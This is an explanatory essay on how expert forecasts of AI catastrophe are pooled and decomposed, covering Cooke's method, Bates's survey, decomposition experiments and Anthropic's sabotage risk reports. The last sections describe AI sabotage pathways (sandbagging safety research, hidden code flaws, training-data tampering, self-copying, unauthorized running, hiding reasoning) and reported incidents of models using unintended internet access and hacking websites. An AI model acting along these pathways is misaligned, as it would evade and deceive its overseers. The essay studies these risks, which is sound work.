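Evaluators can also give some experts more weight than others. The best-known way is Cooke's method, also called the Classical Model, in which experts first answer test questions from their own field whose answers the organizers know or will soon learn. Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, describe the two scores that determine each expert's weight. The calibration score measures whether the truth falls within an expert's ranges as often as it should, and the information score rewards narrow ranges.

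The weighted mean would be 3% if the experts in the example who said 0.5% and 2% did best and each received 40% of the weight, with the other 20% going to the one who said 10%. It would be 24.4% if the two most worried experts did best and each received 40%, with the other 20% going to the one who said 2%.

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2021), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, analyzed 530 experts' answers to 580 test questions. Weighting the experts by performance gave predictions 65% better than combining their medians with equal weights. But part of that gain came from combining the experts' full ranges instead of only their medians, which helped even with equal weights.

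Weights also look better on the questions used to set them than on new ones. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* reports that performance weighting beat equal weighting in 32 of 33 studies when judged on the questions used to set the weights. On questions held back for testing, performance weighting was less statistically accurate than equal weighting, but it still scored higher in 26 of the 33 studies on a measure that rewarded both accuracy and narrow ranges.

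It is hard to find test questions that show who is good at predicting an AI catastrophe. Organizers can ask about next year's AI systems, but someone who predicts those well may be no better at predicting extinction. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, researchers found no meaningful relationship between experts' accuracy on short-range questions and their long-range estimates of risk. Giving more weight to the experts who were more accurate on short-range questions would therefore probably not have changed the experts' pooled estimate much.

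### Which rule predicts best

Recent comparisons don't agree on a best rule, and most of the differences are small. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) pooled the first thirty forecasts on each question in a set of forecasting tournaments and found that the median generally did better than the mean. On 899 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* reports these Brier scores, which are average squared errors, so lower is better:

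| Rule | Brier score, equal weights |
|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 |
| Median | 0.134 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.138 |
| Always answering 36% | 0.230 |

Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved the median's score to 0.121 and the mean's to 0.122, so the weighting mattered more than the choice between median and mean.

In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested whether pairs of language models could match a stronger model when their forecasts were combined. Of 1,121 pairs, 6.2% succeeded using the mean and 4.6% using the geometric mean of odds. On a looser test, which required coming within 5% of the stronger model's score, 30.8% succeeded using the mean and 33.5% using the geometric mean of odds. Fitting the weights to a random half of the questions and testing them on the other half raised the mean's success rate on the stricter test to 28.1%,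 but raised the rate for the geometric mean of odds only to 7.5%. The fitted weights didn't have to add up to one, so they could also correct a pair whose forecasts were too high or too low overall.

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) combines five runs of the same AI forecaster by taking the geometric mean of their odds, a preference it describes as "empirical, not formal". One practical benefit is that a failed run distorts the result less. If four runs return 95% and a fifth fails and returns 50%, the mean probability falls to 86%, but the geometric mean of odds falls only to about 91%.

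All these results come from questions that resolve within months or a few years, and many of the questions are about common events. On such questions the rules often give nearly the same result. For answers of 20%, 40% and 70%, the mean is 43.3% and the geometric mean of odds is 42.2%. In the five-expert panel, the results of these two rules differ by a factor of five.

Brier scores are also bad at detecting errors about rare events. If the true chance is 0.1%, a rule that gives 2% scores on average less than 0.0004 points worse than one that gives 0.1%. That difference is about a twentieth of the gap between the geometric mean of odds and the arithmetic mean in the Metaculus table. It would take several hundred independent questions of this kind to tell the two rules apart reliably. There are no such questions about AI catastrophes, so evaluators have to choose a rule mainly based on what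 the experts' answers mean and how someone plans to use the result.

### Pooling before or after combining the parts

When a panel estimates the probability of each step toward a catastrophe, evaluators can pool the answers for each step and then multiply, or multiply each expert's answers and then pool. The two orders can give very different results. Suppose one expert gives two necessary steps 90% and 10%, and another gives them 10% and 90%. Each expert's product is 9%, so the mean of the products is also 9%. But the mean for each step is 50%, and multiplying the two means gives 25%, almost three times either expert's overall estimate.

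The 25% is too high because it ignores what we would learn about the experts if the first step happened. The expert who gave that step 90% would then deserve nine times as much weight as the one who gave it 10%. This makes the chance of the second step, given the first, 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 90%, or 18%. The chance of both steps is therefore 50% × 18%, or 9%.

The error goes the other way when one expert is more pessimistic about everything. If one gives both steps 90% and the other gives both 10%, the mean of the products is 41%, while multiplying the means still gives 25%. For two steps, the general rule is:

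mean of the products = product of the means + covariance

The covariance is positive when experts who give high answers for one step tend to give high answers for the other. It is +16 percentage points in this example and −16 in the previous one.

Taking the median for each part can give the wrong total even when the parts only have to be added. Suppose at most one of three kinds of catastrophe can happen. One expert gives them probabilities of 5%, 5% and 0%, another 5%, 0% and 5%, and a third 0%, 5% and 5%. Each expert's total is 10%, but the median for each kind is 5%, so the medians add up to 15%. With other answers, the sum can be too low. The expert with the middle estimate for one kind of catastrophe may not have it for another, so the sum of the medians may not match any expert's total.

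Arithmetic means add up correctly as long as the same people answer every question, but they don't multiply correctly, as the two-step example shows. The geometric mean of probabilities, which skips the conversion to odds, does multiply correctly. It gives 30% for each step in the first example, and 30% × 30% is the correct 9%. But in the five-expert panel, it gives a 2.2% chance of catastrophe and an 84.8% chance of no catastrophe, which add up to 87% instead of 100%. Converting to odds first makes the total 100%, but the pooled steps then no longer multiply correctly.

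### The case of "Dissolving AI Risk"

The order of operations is central to Bates's 1.6% estimate. In 2022, Bates surveyed 42 readers of three online forums, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. They estimated the probabilities of six stages adapted from Carlsmith's chain, assuming that artificial general intelligence is invented and setting no deadline for the catastrophe. One added stage excluded cases in which people deliberately tell the AI to do something catastrophic.

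The group's estimates for the six stages, averaged using the geometric mean of odds, were 97.2%, 72.8%, 62.5%, 85.1%, 57.0% and 87.2%, which multiply to 18.7%. Respondents' direct estimates for the whole chain averaged 23.2% by the same method.

Bates then created 5,000 synthetic forecasts. For each one, a computer drew one respondent's answer at random for every stage, usually mixing several people's answers, and multiplied them. The headline 1.6% is the geometric mean of odds of the 5,000 products. In reply to a question, Bates also calculated the result with each person's answers kept together:

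| Method | Geometric mean of odds | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|
| Pool each stage, then multiply | 18.7% | about 9.6% |
| Multiply each person's own answers, then pool | 2.3% | 17.3% |
| Multiply randomly mixed answers, then pool | 1.6% | 9.6% |

The top right figure follows from the one at the bottom, because the arithmetic mean gives the same result in either order when the draws are independent. With the geometric mean of odds, changing only the order changes the result from 18.7% to 1.6%. This mean gives extra weight to probabilities close to 0% or 100%. Many estimates for single stages are close to 100%, which raises their averages, while many of the products are close to 0%, which lowers their average.

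Mixing people's answers lowers the arithmetic mean from 17.3% to 9.6%, which suggests that respondents who worried about one stage tended to worry about others. Bates accepted that mixing could have roughly halved the result, but thought the main conclusion would still hold.

Bates treats the closeness of 18.7% and 23.2% as a sign that people answered consistently, but the second row of the table makes this doubtful. Multiplying each person's answers together and averaging the products in the same way produces only a tenth of the figure that people gave directly.

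#### Why the essay distrusts the mean

When the stages' probabilities are multiplied, one low estimate keeps the product low, however high the others are. Four stages at 60% and one at 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and adding a sixth at 100% doesn't raise that. Slightly more than half of the synthetic forecasts were therefore below 3%, while about 5% of them were at 50% or higher. Bates concludes that we probably live in a world where the risk is low, and that the mean is misleading because a few very dangerous worlds account for most of it.

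The method comes from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about why we see no aliens. If a coin flip decided whether the universe contained ten billion other civilizations or none, the mean would be five billion, but it would not be surprising to see none.

Several critics replied that this reasoning works for a number of civilizations but not for a probability. One gave the example of a fair coin flip that determines which of two biased coins to flip next, where one lands heads 99% of the time and the other 1%. The chance that the second flip lands heads is 50%, the arithmetic mean. The critic calculated that the geometric mean would give 9.9% for heads, and the same for tails.

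That calculation used the geometric mean of probabilities. Bates had used the geometric mean of odds, which gives the correct 50%, and clarified the essay's wording. But this method gives the right answer there only because 99% and 1% are equally far from 50%, so the critic offered another example, in which the chance of winning a bet is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. The true chance is 25%, but the geometric mean of odds gives about 9%. If the bet pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss, accepting it gains $5 on average, but a person who trusts the 9% would refuse it.

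The essay's results have the same problem. According to one critic's reading, 7.6% of the simulated worlds had a risk above 35%. If these are possible worlds, they contribute at least 2.7% (0.076 × 35%) to the overall risk, which is more than the headline estimate of 1.6%.

Bates replied that either average was defensible and that the full distribution mattered more than any summary. In an analogy from the discussion, a house with an estimated 10% yearly risk of fire may be well wired, with a 1% risk, or badly wired, with a 50% risk. The owner should find out who did the wiring before deciding what to do. This is a good argument for research, but it doesn't justify the 1.6% figure, because an owner who can't find out still faces a 10% risk. The survey also measured opinions, and it isn't clear that each mixture of opinions corresponds to a way the world might be.

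Bates wrote the essay for a contest run by the Future Fund, a grantmaker that put the risk at about 15% and had said that a figure as low as 3% would greatly change its plans. Of the two averages, 1.6% and 9.6%, only the first was low enough to meet that standard.

### How far panels disagree

Real panels disagree even more than the five-expert panel. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 88 superforecasters estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Among those who gave an answer above zero, the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest. The answers of most of the 29 AI experts were spread fairly evenly from about one in a thousand to near certainty.

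The groups' medians were much closer together, at 0.38% for the superforecasters and 3% for the AI experts. The gap between them was larger for nearer dates:

| Extinction from AI by | Superforecasters' median | AI experts' median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | about 37 |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | about 8 |

Some of the spread among very small estimates may mean little, since few people can intuitively grasp the difference between one in a billion and one in a trillion. The disagreement between 0.1% and 50% matters more, because those estimates would justify very different policies.

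A pooled figure can hide how much the experts disagree. A median of 2%, such as the LEAP experts' forecast for 2050, could come from a panel whose members all said 2% or from one whose answers ran from 0.1% to 50%. If they all said 2%, a decision-maker might reasonably act on that figure. If their answers varied that widely, the mean could be six times the median, and it might be worth paying for research into why they disagree. The Delphi study's means can hide similar splits. If evaluators publish the individual answers, readers can check for such splits and combine the answers using a different rule.

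## Whether splitting the question improves the estimate

Splitting a question replaces one uncertain estimate with several, each with its own error. It improves accuracy only if the combined estimate has a smaller error than a direct estimate would.

### How errors combine

Errors partly cancel when the parts add up to the whole. If the errors are independent, some parts will be too high while others are too low. The variance, which for unbiased estimates is the average squared error, follows a simple rule:

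variance of the sum = sum of the parts' variances

Suppose an evaluator gives each of five kinds of catastrophe a 2% chance, and no two can happen together. The total is then 10%. If each estimate has a typical error of one percentage point and the errors are independent, the total has a typical error of √5, or about 2.2 points. The typical error is therefore less than a quarter of the total, compared with half of each separate estimate.

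In a chain, relative errors build up. The same rule applies to the logarithms of the estimates, so if each of n steps is typically off by a factor of f, and the errors are independent:

typical error of the product ≈ f^√n

With six steps that are each off by a factor of 1.25, the product is typically off by a factor of 1.7. If all six errors point the same way, it is off by 1.25⁶, or 3.8.

A bias that affects every part doesn't cancel, whether the parts are added or multiplied. If every part is 20% too high, their sum is also 20% too high, and the product of six parts is about three times the correct value.

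A chain of estimates can still be more accurate than a direct estimate if the direct estimate is bad enough. Someone whose direct estimates are typically off by a factor of ten would do better with six steps as long as each step is off by less than a factor of about 2.6 if the errors are independent, or 1.5 if they all point the same way. Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer make this kind of comparison for random error, which is a separate problem from shared bias, in *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* (1988).

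Splitting by scenario, as the doom-debate website does, is safer because the total is a weighted average of the risks in each scenario. Suppose two scenarios are equally likely, the chance of disaster is 30% in one and 10% in the other, and the estimates of the two risks and the weight between them are each typically off by 10 points. The total is 20%, with a typical error of about 7 points. The errors in the two risks partly cancel, and an error in the weight matters little because the two risks are fairly close.

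### Experiments with people

Most experiments have used quantities that researchers can look up. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, asked 151 students questions such as how many pounds of tobacco the United States produced in 1969. Half the students answered directly. The rest estimated components such as the population, the share of people who smoked and how much each smoker used, and the researchers combined the answers.

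Splitting did worse in only one of 13 comparisons and significantly better in nine. It helped most on the questions the students knew least about. For tobacco, 64% of the direct estimates were off by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of the split ones. Splitting made almost no difference for the number of American families, which students could already estimate quite well.

Later experiments also found cases where splitting made estimates less accurate. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, tested 280 people on ten quantities. The table shows the factor by which a typical estimate was off, so 2 means double or half the right answer.

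| Quantity | Direct | Split |
|---|---|---|
| US car accidents per year | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| World wheat harvest in bushels | 45.7 | 6.9 |
| Area of the US in square miles | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Athletic shoes made per year | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Men's pants made per year | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Bank failures in a year | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 4.9 | 46.8 |
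| Circumference of a 50-cent coin in inches | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Number of US presidents | 1.2 | 1.4 |

The first six quantities are above three million, and splitting improved the estimates for five of them. The other four are about 4,000 or less, and splitting made the estimates worse for three. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the gain on the large quantities as roughly 20-fold, but they got that figure by subtracting one error factor from the other. Dividing them gives a median improvement of about fourfold, which is still substantial.

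Splitting the question about Argentine immigrants went wrong because the parts were no easier to estimate than the whole. People disagreed about each part as much as about the total, and their errors weren't independent. They even misjudged the population of the United States, one of the parts, by a median factor of about two. MacGregor and Armstrong recommend splitting only when the quantity is both extreme and very uncertain and people can estimate the parts more reliably.

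In *Divide and conquer?*, Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993) found that splitting a question did not significantly improve accuracy, whether the researchers or the participants chose the parts. People who estimated directly tended to guess too low, while those who split the question tended to guess too high. MacGregor also warns, in the review *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, that multiplication is especially sensitive to correlated errors.

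It is unclear whether an AI catastrophe meets the conditions for splitting. Its probability is very uncertain and may be extremely small. MacGregor and Armstrong expected people to overestimate numbers like one in 10 million, but they didn't test any. The parts also aren't clearly easier to estimate. Two of the reviewers of Carlsmith's chain, Thorstad and Kokotajlo, almost agreed about the first premise, but their answers for the third differed by a factor of 750.

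*Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996) reports one of the few experiments on probabilities. Graduate business students answered 32 general-knowledge questions, either directly or by estimating probabilities conditional on a related event. The split answers were more accurate, and more consistent when students repeated the questionnaire. This supports splitting by scenario more than splitting into long chains. Part of the benefit came from making answers less extreme, which helps people who are overconfident about general knowledge but could make the estimate worse if the right answer is one in a thousand.

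The forum post *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak* similarly argues that the research offers little support for multiplying the probabilities of yes-or-no events. It quotes a 2006 review that found few controlled comparisons of any kind and warned that splitting can backfire when the parts are unfamiliar or the extra questions tire people. A commenter adds that people who split a question probably think about it longer, which could explain some of the gains. The post proposes a test in which four forecasters make 70 forecasts, spending 20 minutes on each whether or not they split the question.

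### Experiments with language models

Seventy forecasts would probably be too few to detect a modest benefit, but language models can make hundreds cheaply. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested 38 prompts on four models from 2024, using 100 questions. The models' average Brier scores were between 0.208 and 0.227. An event-decomposition prompt made the score worse by 0.007, and a prompt for a Fermi estimate, which builds an answer from rough guesses about its parts, made it worse by 0.008, but neither difference was statistically significant. A prompt for Bayesian reasoning made the score significantly worse, by 0.030. It also moved the forecasts further from 50% than any other prompt did, so overconfidence may partly explain the worse score.

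A test with newer models was more favorable. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had an AI agent write three to five sub-questions for each of 500 questions. GPT-5 researched and forecast the sub-questions, and Gemini 3 Pro received the results before giving its final forecast. Gemini's Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. When Bosse and colleagues repeatedly resampled the questions, forecasts made with sub-questions scored better in 94.4% of the resamples, which is good but not conclusive evidence that sub-questions help.

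The sub-questions also brought in extra research, done two days after the original research, so some of the gain may come from more effort or fresher news. Bosse and colleagues also break down the score. With sub-questions, the forecasts matched real frequencies better (a calibration error of 0.008 instead of 0.026) but were slightly worse at separating events that happened from events that didn't (0.083 instead of 0.091, where higher is better). The sub-questions therefore seem to have corrected the general level of the forecasts without helping the model tell which events were more likely.

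In both of these tests, the model still produced the final probability itself. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) describes a system that calculates it. The system starts with the odds of the event and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each factor, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the event will happen than if it won't. Two factors that each have a ratio of 3 would together raise a 10% chance (odds of 1 to 9) to 50% (even odds). But this assumes that the factors are independent once we know whether the event happens. If both are reports of the same fact, the ratio should be counted only once, which gives 25%.

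Another system, *CHAIN* (2026), removes duplicate causal paths before merging the rest with a version of the OR formula. It was more accurate and better calibrated than rival methods on eight sets of questions. But it also weighs evidence and merges sources in its own way, so splitting may not account for all of the improvement.

#### Making the parts agree

Models that answer related questions separately often contradict themselves. For example, a model might give a candidate a higher chance of winning by at least 5% than by at least 1%. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to read a group of related forecasts and the reasoning behind them, then revise the forecasts together. The table shows how this and some simpler methods changed the Brier score of a GPT-5.1 forecaster.

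| Method | Change in Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Trained model revises the forecasts together | −9.3% |
| Average of ten runs on the same question | −6.6% |
| Move the forecasts to the nearest consistent set | −2.8% |
| Trained model without the reasoning | −2.7% |
| Untrained model revises the forecasts | +4.0% |

The third and fifth methods removed every contradiction, but one helped only a little and the other made the forecasts worse. If someone's figures for the parts add up to 30% and their figure for the whole is 10%, scaling the parts down to fit makes the answers consistent but doesn't show which figure was wrong. Re-examining the reasons behind the figures is better. Averaging ten runs without any related questions gave about 70% of the best method's gain, so a fair test of splitting should allow the direct forecaster as many attempts as the one who splits the question.

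#### Choosing the parts

Language models may also be bad at choosing which sub-questions to ask. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) asked models to name in advance the sub-questions their forecasts would depend on. They then ran each forecast many times and looked for factual questions that the runs answered differently and that could have changed the conclusion. The two lists overlapped less than they would have with randomly shuffled labels.

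On whether Frontier Airlines would go bankrupt, for instance, a model named the airline's cash reserves in advance as a factor. But if every run treats the cash the same way, the cash can't explain why the runs' forecasts differ. They might differ instead because the runs give different weight to a rival's recent bankruptcy. The cash can still have a large effect on every forecast, so the result is stronger evidence that models can't predict their own disagreements than that they split questions badly.

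### Whether the parts explain disagreement

Splitting an estimate might show why people disagree, even if it doesn't make the estimate more accurate. The adversarial collaboration that produced estimates of 20% and 0.12% for an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was designed to test this. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 skeptics for eight weeks in 2023. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

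The groups began at 25% and 0.10%, so they moved only slightly closer. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates cited events outside the project, saying that policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

Participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. For a typical pair from opposite camps, learning the answer would narrow the gap between their estimates from 22.7 percentage points to an expected 21.5, or by about 5%.

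This number is small for a mathematical reason. A person's current estimate should already equal the average of the estimates they would hold after each possible answer, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. Say a concerned person at 20% and a skeptic at 1% both see a 30% chance that a test finds dangerous abilities. If it does, the concerned person moves to 34% and the skeptic to 2.4%. If it doesn't, they move to 14% and 0.4%. The gap becomes 31.6 or 13.6 points, and the weighted average is still the original 19. A question can be expected to narrow the gap between two people only if they disagree about how likely each answer is.

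The Forecasting Research Institute similarly argues that if one question could settle most of a large disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already. Several questions together might resolve more of it, but the institute didn't ask how the answers were related, so nobody knows how much.

The groups' longer-range beliefs were more revealing. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, and the median concerned participant 88%. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the skeptics by 2450. The groups gave similar chances of a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the skeptics. Much of the dispute therefore seems to be about timing and how bad the outcome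 would be.

Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which skeptics tended to distrust. One commenter on the institute's summary suggested that this difference may come from the positions the groups hold, not from a general preference for one kind of argument. On this view, people who predict something unprecedented have to explain how it would happen, while skeptics can point out that it never has. Either way, a more detailed chain of steps is unlikely to persuade someone who doubts that such chains can predict the future.

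#### Conditional trees

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for better questions by interviewing 21 experts and three superforecasters. They asked each person which events would change their estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their own estimate of that chance.

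From these estimates, McCaslin and colleagues calculated how informative each question was, on a scale where 100% means as informative as learning whether AI causes extinction. The best question, about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffectual response, scored 6.34%. The next best, at 3.55%, was whether AI would, by 2030, do something like freeze the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year.

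The scores are low, but the best of ten popular AI questions from forecasting websites scored only 0.28%. Among questions with answers by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. Interviews are therefore a good way to find warning signs that people would take seriously. However, the method took a lot of work, and the scores come from only eight people, who were relatively skeptical about AI risk. The experts in the study were more interested in whether developers could make AI safe, so questions chosen for one group may not suit the other.

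### Scoring the forecasts so far

The short-range forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament are among the few in this debate that researchers have been able to score. The Forecasting Research Institute checked them in 2025 and found the experts and superforecasters about equally accurate, so the results give little reason to prefer either group's view of the next century.

Even if one group had clearly forecast more accurately, that might not have settled much. Rosenberg and colleagues note that the two groups often agreed about near-term AI developments while disagreeing about extinction. Many of the short-range questions therefore couldn't have tested that disagreement.

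Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens is an even slower test. The groups' median forecasts for human extinction from AI by 2030 were 0.0001% for superforecasters and 0.02% for AI experts. If humanity survives to 2030, someone who now thinks the two forecasts are equally likely to be right should raise their confidence in the superforecasters from 50% to 50.005%. The medians for 2050 were 0.03% and 1.1%, so survival until then would raise it only to about 50.3%.

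## From separate pathways to one verdict in developers' risk reports

AI developers have to decide now whether to use and sell their systems, without waiting decades to learn whose forecast was right. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes risk reports that divide the danger into pathways and assess each one. The reports end with a verdict in words, such as "very low", instead of a probability.

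### Nine pathways and three shared claims

Anthropic (2025) published the first of these reports, a pilot based on Claude Opus 4, in October 2025. The top event was "sabotage", meaning harmful actions an AI system takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Deliberate misuse by people didn't count. Anthropic examined nine pathways, including deliberately poor work on safety research, hidden flaws in code, tampering with the training data of later models, and interference with government decisions.

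Three general claims about Opus 4 supported the case on most of the pathways:

- It is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that need more than tens of minutes of independent work.
- On complex tasks, it can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks.
- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one interaction to the next.

For each pathway, Anthropic then graded the reassurance from the model's apparent lack of bad goals, from monitoring and from other factors as weak, moderate or strong. The pathway it was least able to rule out was leaking company information, which would take only a few simple actions but is also the furthest from a catastrophe.

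Anthropic argued that the nine pathways were "sufficiently representative", so a strong case against each would give fairly high assurance against the whole risk. It expected nearly all of the risk to come from the nine pathways or from similar ones that the same safeguards would address. It concluded that the overall risk was very low but not completely negligible, though it gave no formula for combining the nine assessments. Anthropic added that it didn't understand the pathways well enough to agree on a precise probability.

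Without numbers, it is hard to tell whether nine small risks are still small together. Nine independent pathways, each with a 0.4% chance of leading to harm, would give a total of about 3.5%. But most of these pathways require the model to have dangerous goals, so they are not independent. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the model has such goals, that each pathway would then independently have a 20% chance of leading to harm, and that no pathway could lead to harm without them. Each pathway still has a 0.4% chance overall, but the total is only 1.7%, and adding more pathways could never raise it above 2%. The verdict then depends much more on how sure Anthropic is about the model's goals than on the nine separate analyses.

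In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) explain that they avoided the term "safety case" because it might imply that they had met a risk limit set in advance, when they were only describing the risk as they saw it. The work took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people, according to Bowman's *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (2025).

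### The same words for a weaker case

In February 2026 Anthropic published a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, and again found the risk "very low but not negligible". This time it made four general claims, according to a review by METR (2026). The pilot's first claim was about what the model couldn't do, but the first claim here was that any model Anthropic trains in the near future with its current methods is relatively unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals.

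A company-wide Risk Report from the same month assessed several threats separately. For sabotage, Anthropic kept eight of the nine pathways and dropped leaks, which had been the hardest to rule out in the pilot. Dropping leaks is defensible because a leak is so far removed from a catastrophe, but it also makes a reassuring verdict easier to reach.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), from April, covers Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model that Anthropic offered only to certain customers. It comes closer to stating a rule. A model can cause harm through a pathway only if it attempts something harmful and the attempt succeeds, so Anthropic assesses these separately:

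P(harm through a pathway) = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt)

If an attempt had a 2% chance of happening and a 10% chance of succeeding, the chance of a successful attempt would be 0.2%. Anthropic gave no such numbers, and it still had no formula for combining the pathways.

The pilot and the April report have six pathways in common, so we can compare their grades:

| Pathway | Reassurance from the model's goals, October 2025 | April 2026 | Reassurance from monitoring, October 2025 | April 2026 |
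|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately poor safety research | strong | moderate | weak | weak |
| Targeted sabotage of safety research | moderate | moderate | moderate | moderate |
| Hidden flaws in code | moderate | moderate | moderate | moderate |
| Tampering with training data | strong | moderate | moderate | weak |
| Copying itself to outside computers | moderate | moderate | strong | weak |
| Running without permission inside the company | moderate | weak | weak | weak |

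Five of the 12 grades fell and none rose. The verdict changed only from "very low" to "very low, but higher than for previous models". The grades aren't probabilities, and Anthropic also considered other factors, so the risk may not have risen much. Even so, "very low" evidently covers a wide range.

Anthropic also applied the April verdict both to the risk its own systems add to the risk from other developers and to the risk from the whole industry if every developer had similar models and practices. If ten such developers each posed an independent risk of 0.1%, the industry's total would be about 1%, and "very low" would have to describe both figures.

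The verdict is also easy to misread as the probability of a catastrophe. Anthropic is most concerned with actions that would greatly increase the chance of a later disaster, and gives a proportional increase of at least 50% as an example. If the chance of a catastrophe were otherwise 4%, a 50% increase would raise it to 6%. A 1% chance of such an action would then add 0.02 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe. Two readers who took "very low" to mean 1% could therefore differ by a factor of 50 on the added risk of catastrophe, depending on whether they applied the 1% to the action or to the catastrophe.

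The top event also changed between reports. The February report on Opus 4.6 included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations, but the April report excluded "honest mistakes". A narrower definition can lower the assessed risk even when the model is no safer.

A risk report can also analyze a danger without showing how it affected the verdict. In April, Anthropic analyzed the chance that misaligned behavior might spread between copies of a model in use. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* largely agrees with the analysis but objects that the later sections, including the overall assessments, never refer to it. This is slightly unfair, because the discussion of targeted sabotage does refer to it, but the overall assessments don't, so readers can't tell how much the analysis affected the verdict.

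### A formula with words in place of numbers

Anthropic published its second company-wide Risk Report in August 2026. The report raised its rating of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

This report does have a rule for addition, as the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, explains. Anthropic defines the risk as the total expected harm from misalignment, after safeguards. It sets aside misalignment that someone engineers on purpose, along with any harm outside its eight pathways, and divides the rest into three kinds. For each kind:

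expected harm = chance that it exists × harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards miss

Anthropic's claims fill in the formula roughly as follows:

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Harm if it does | Share that safeguards miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | high | low | low |
| Unknown, across many situations | very low | no rating | somewhat low |
| Unknown, only in particular situations | low, combined with harm | see previous column | low |

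The formula adds up kinds of misalignment, not the eight pathways. A separate claim is that the pathways represent the danger well enough. thezvi disagrees, because Anthropic chose the pathways and then worked on defenses against them. Success against those pathways is weak evidence about unexpected ones.

Ratings such as "low" can be multiplied only loosely. Two "low" factors could give a "very low" product, as 2% and 10% give 0.2%, but only if "low" means something that small. Addition is stricter, because a total can't be smaller than its largest part. Anthropic rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", and thezvi points out that this alone makes the total at least "low". But Anthropic also wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low", and that it chose "low" because of increased uncertainty. The two statements are compatible only if "low" sometimes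 means "low or less".

As in the pilot, much of the argument rests on a shared claim, here that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. Anthropic concedes that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. It needs the claim because much of its evidence is that it has not seen serious misalignment. Suppose the chance of serious hidden misalignment is 5% before any testing. Finding nothing lowers that chance to about 0.5% if tests and monitoring would reveal such misalignment 90% of the time, but only to about 4% if they would reveal it 20% of the time.

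There is some reason to doubt the argument that Anthropic would have seen signs if its models had hidden goals. According to thezvi, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review old records. These incidents don't show that the models had hidden goals.

Anthropic's report gives four threats separate verdicts, none above "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic also retroactively changed its rating for chemical and biological weapons of known types after discovering that a safety filter had had a gap for eleven months. The discovery changed only what Anthropic knew about the danger in February. This is a good reason to allow in any verdict for the possibility that safeguards aren't working as the developer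 believes.

No published definition gives a probability for "very low" or "low", so two people can accept every argument in the report and still disagree about which label fits. For automated research, Anthropic reports that its staff have no consensus on a specific likelihood. For misalignment, thezvi leans toward calling the risk "medium".

### Accepting the verdict but not the argument

Anthropic asked METR to review the pilot and gave it access to unpublished evidence. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) separately rates the overall conclusion, each pathway and each general claim. METR agreed that all nine pathways contributed little risk, and that low risk on all nine implied low risk overall. But it only "mostly" agreed with the claims about hiding reasoning and dangerous goals, which support many of the pathway assessments.

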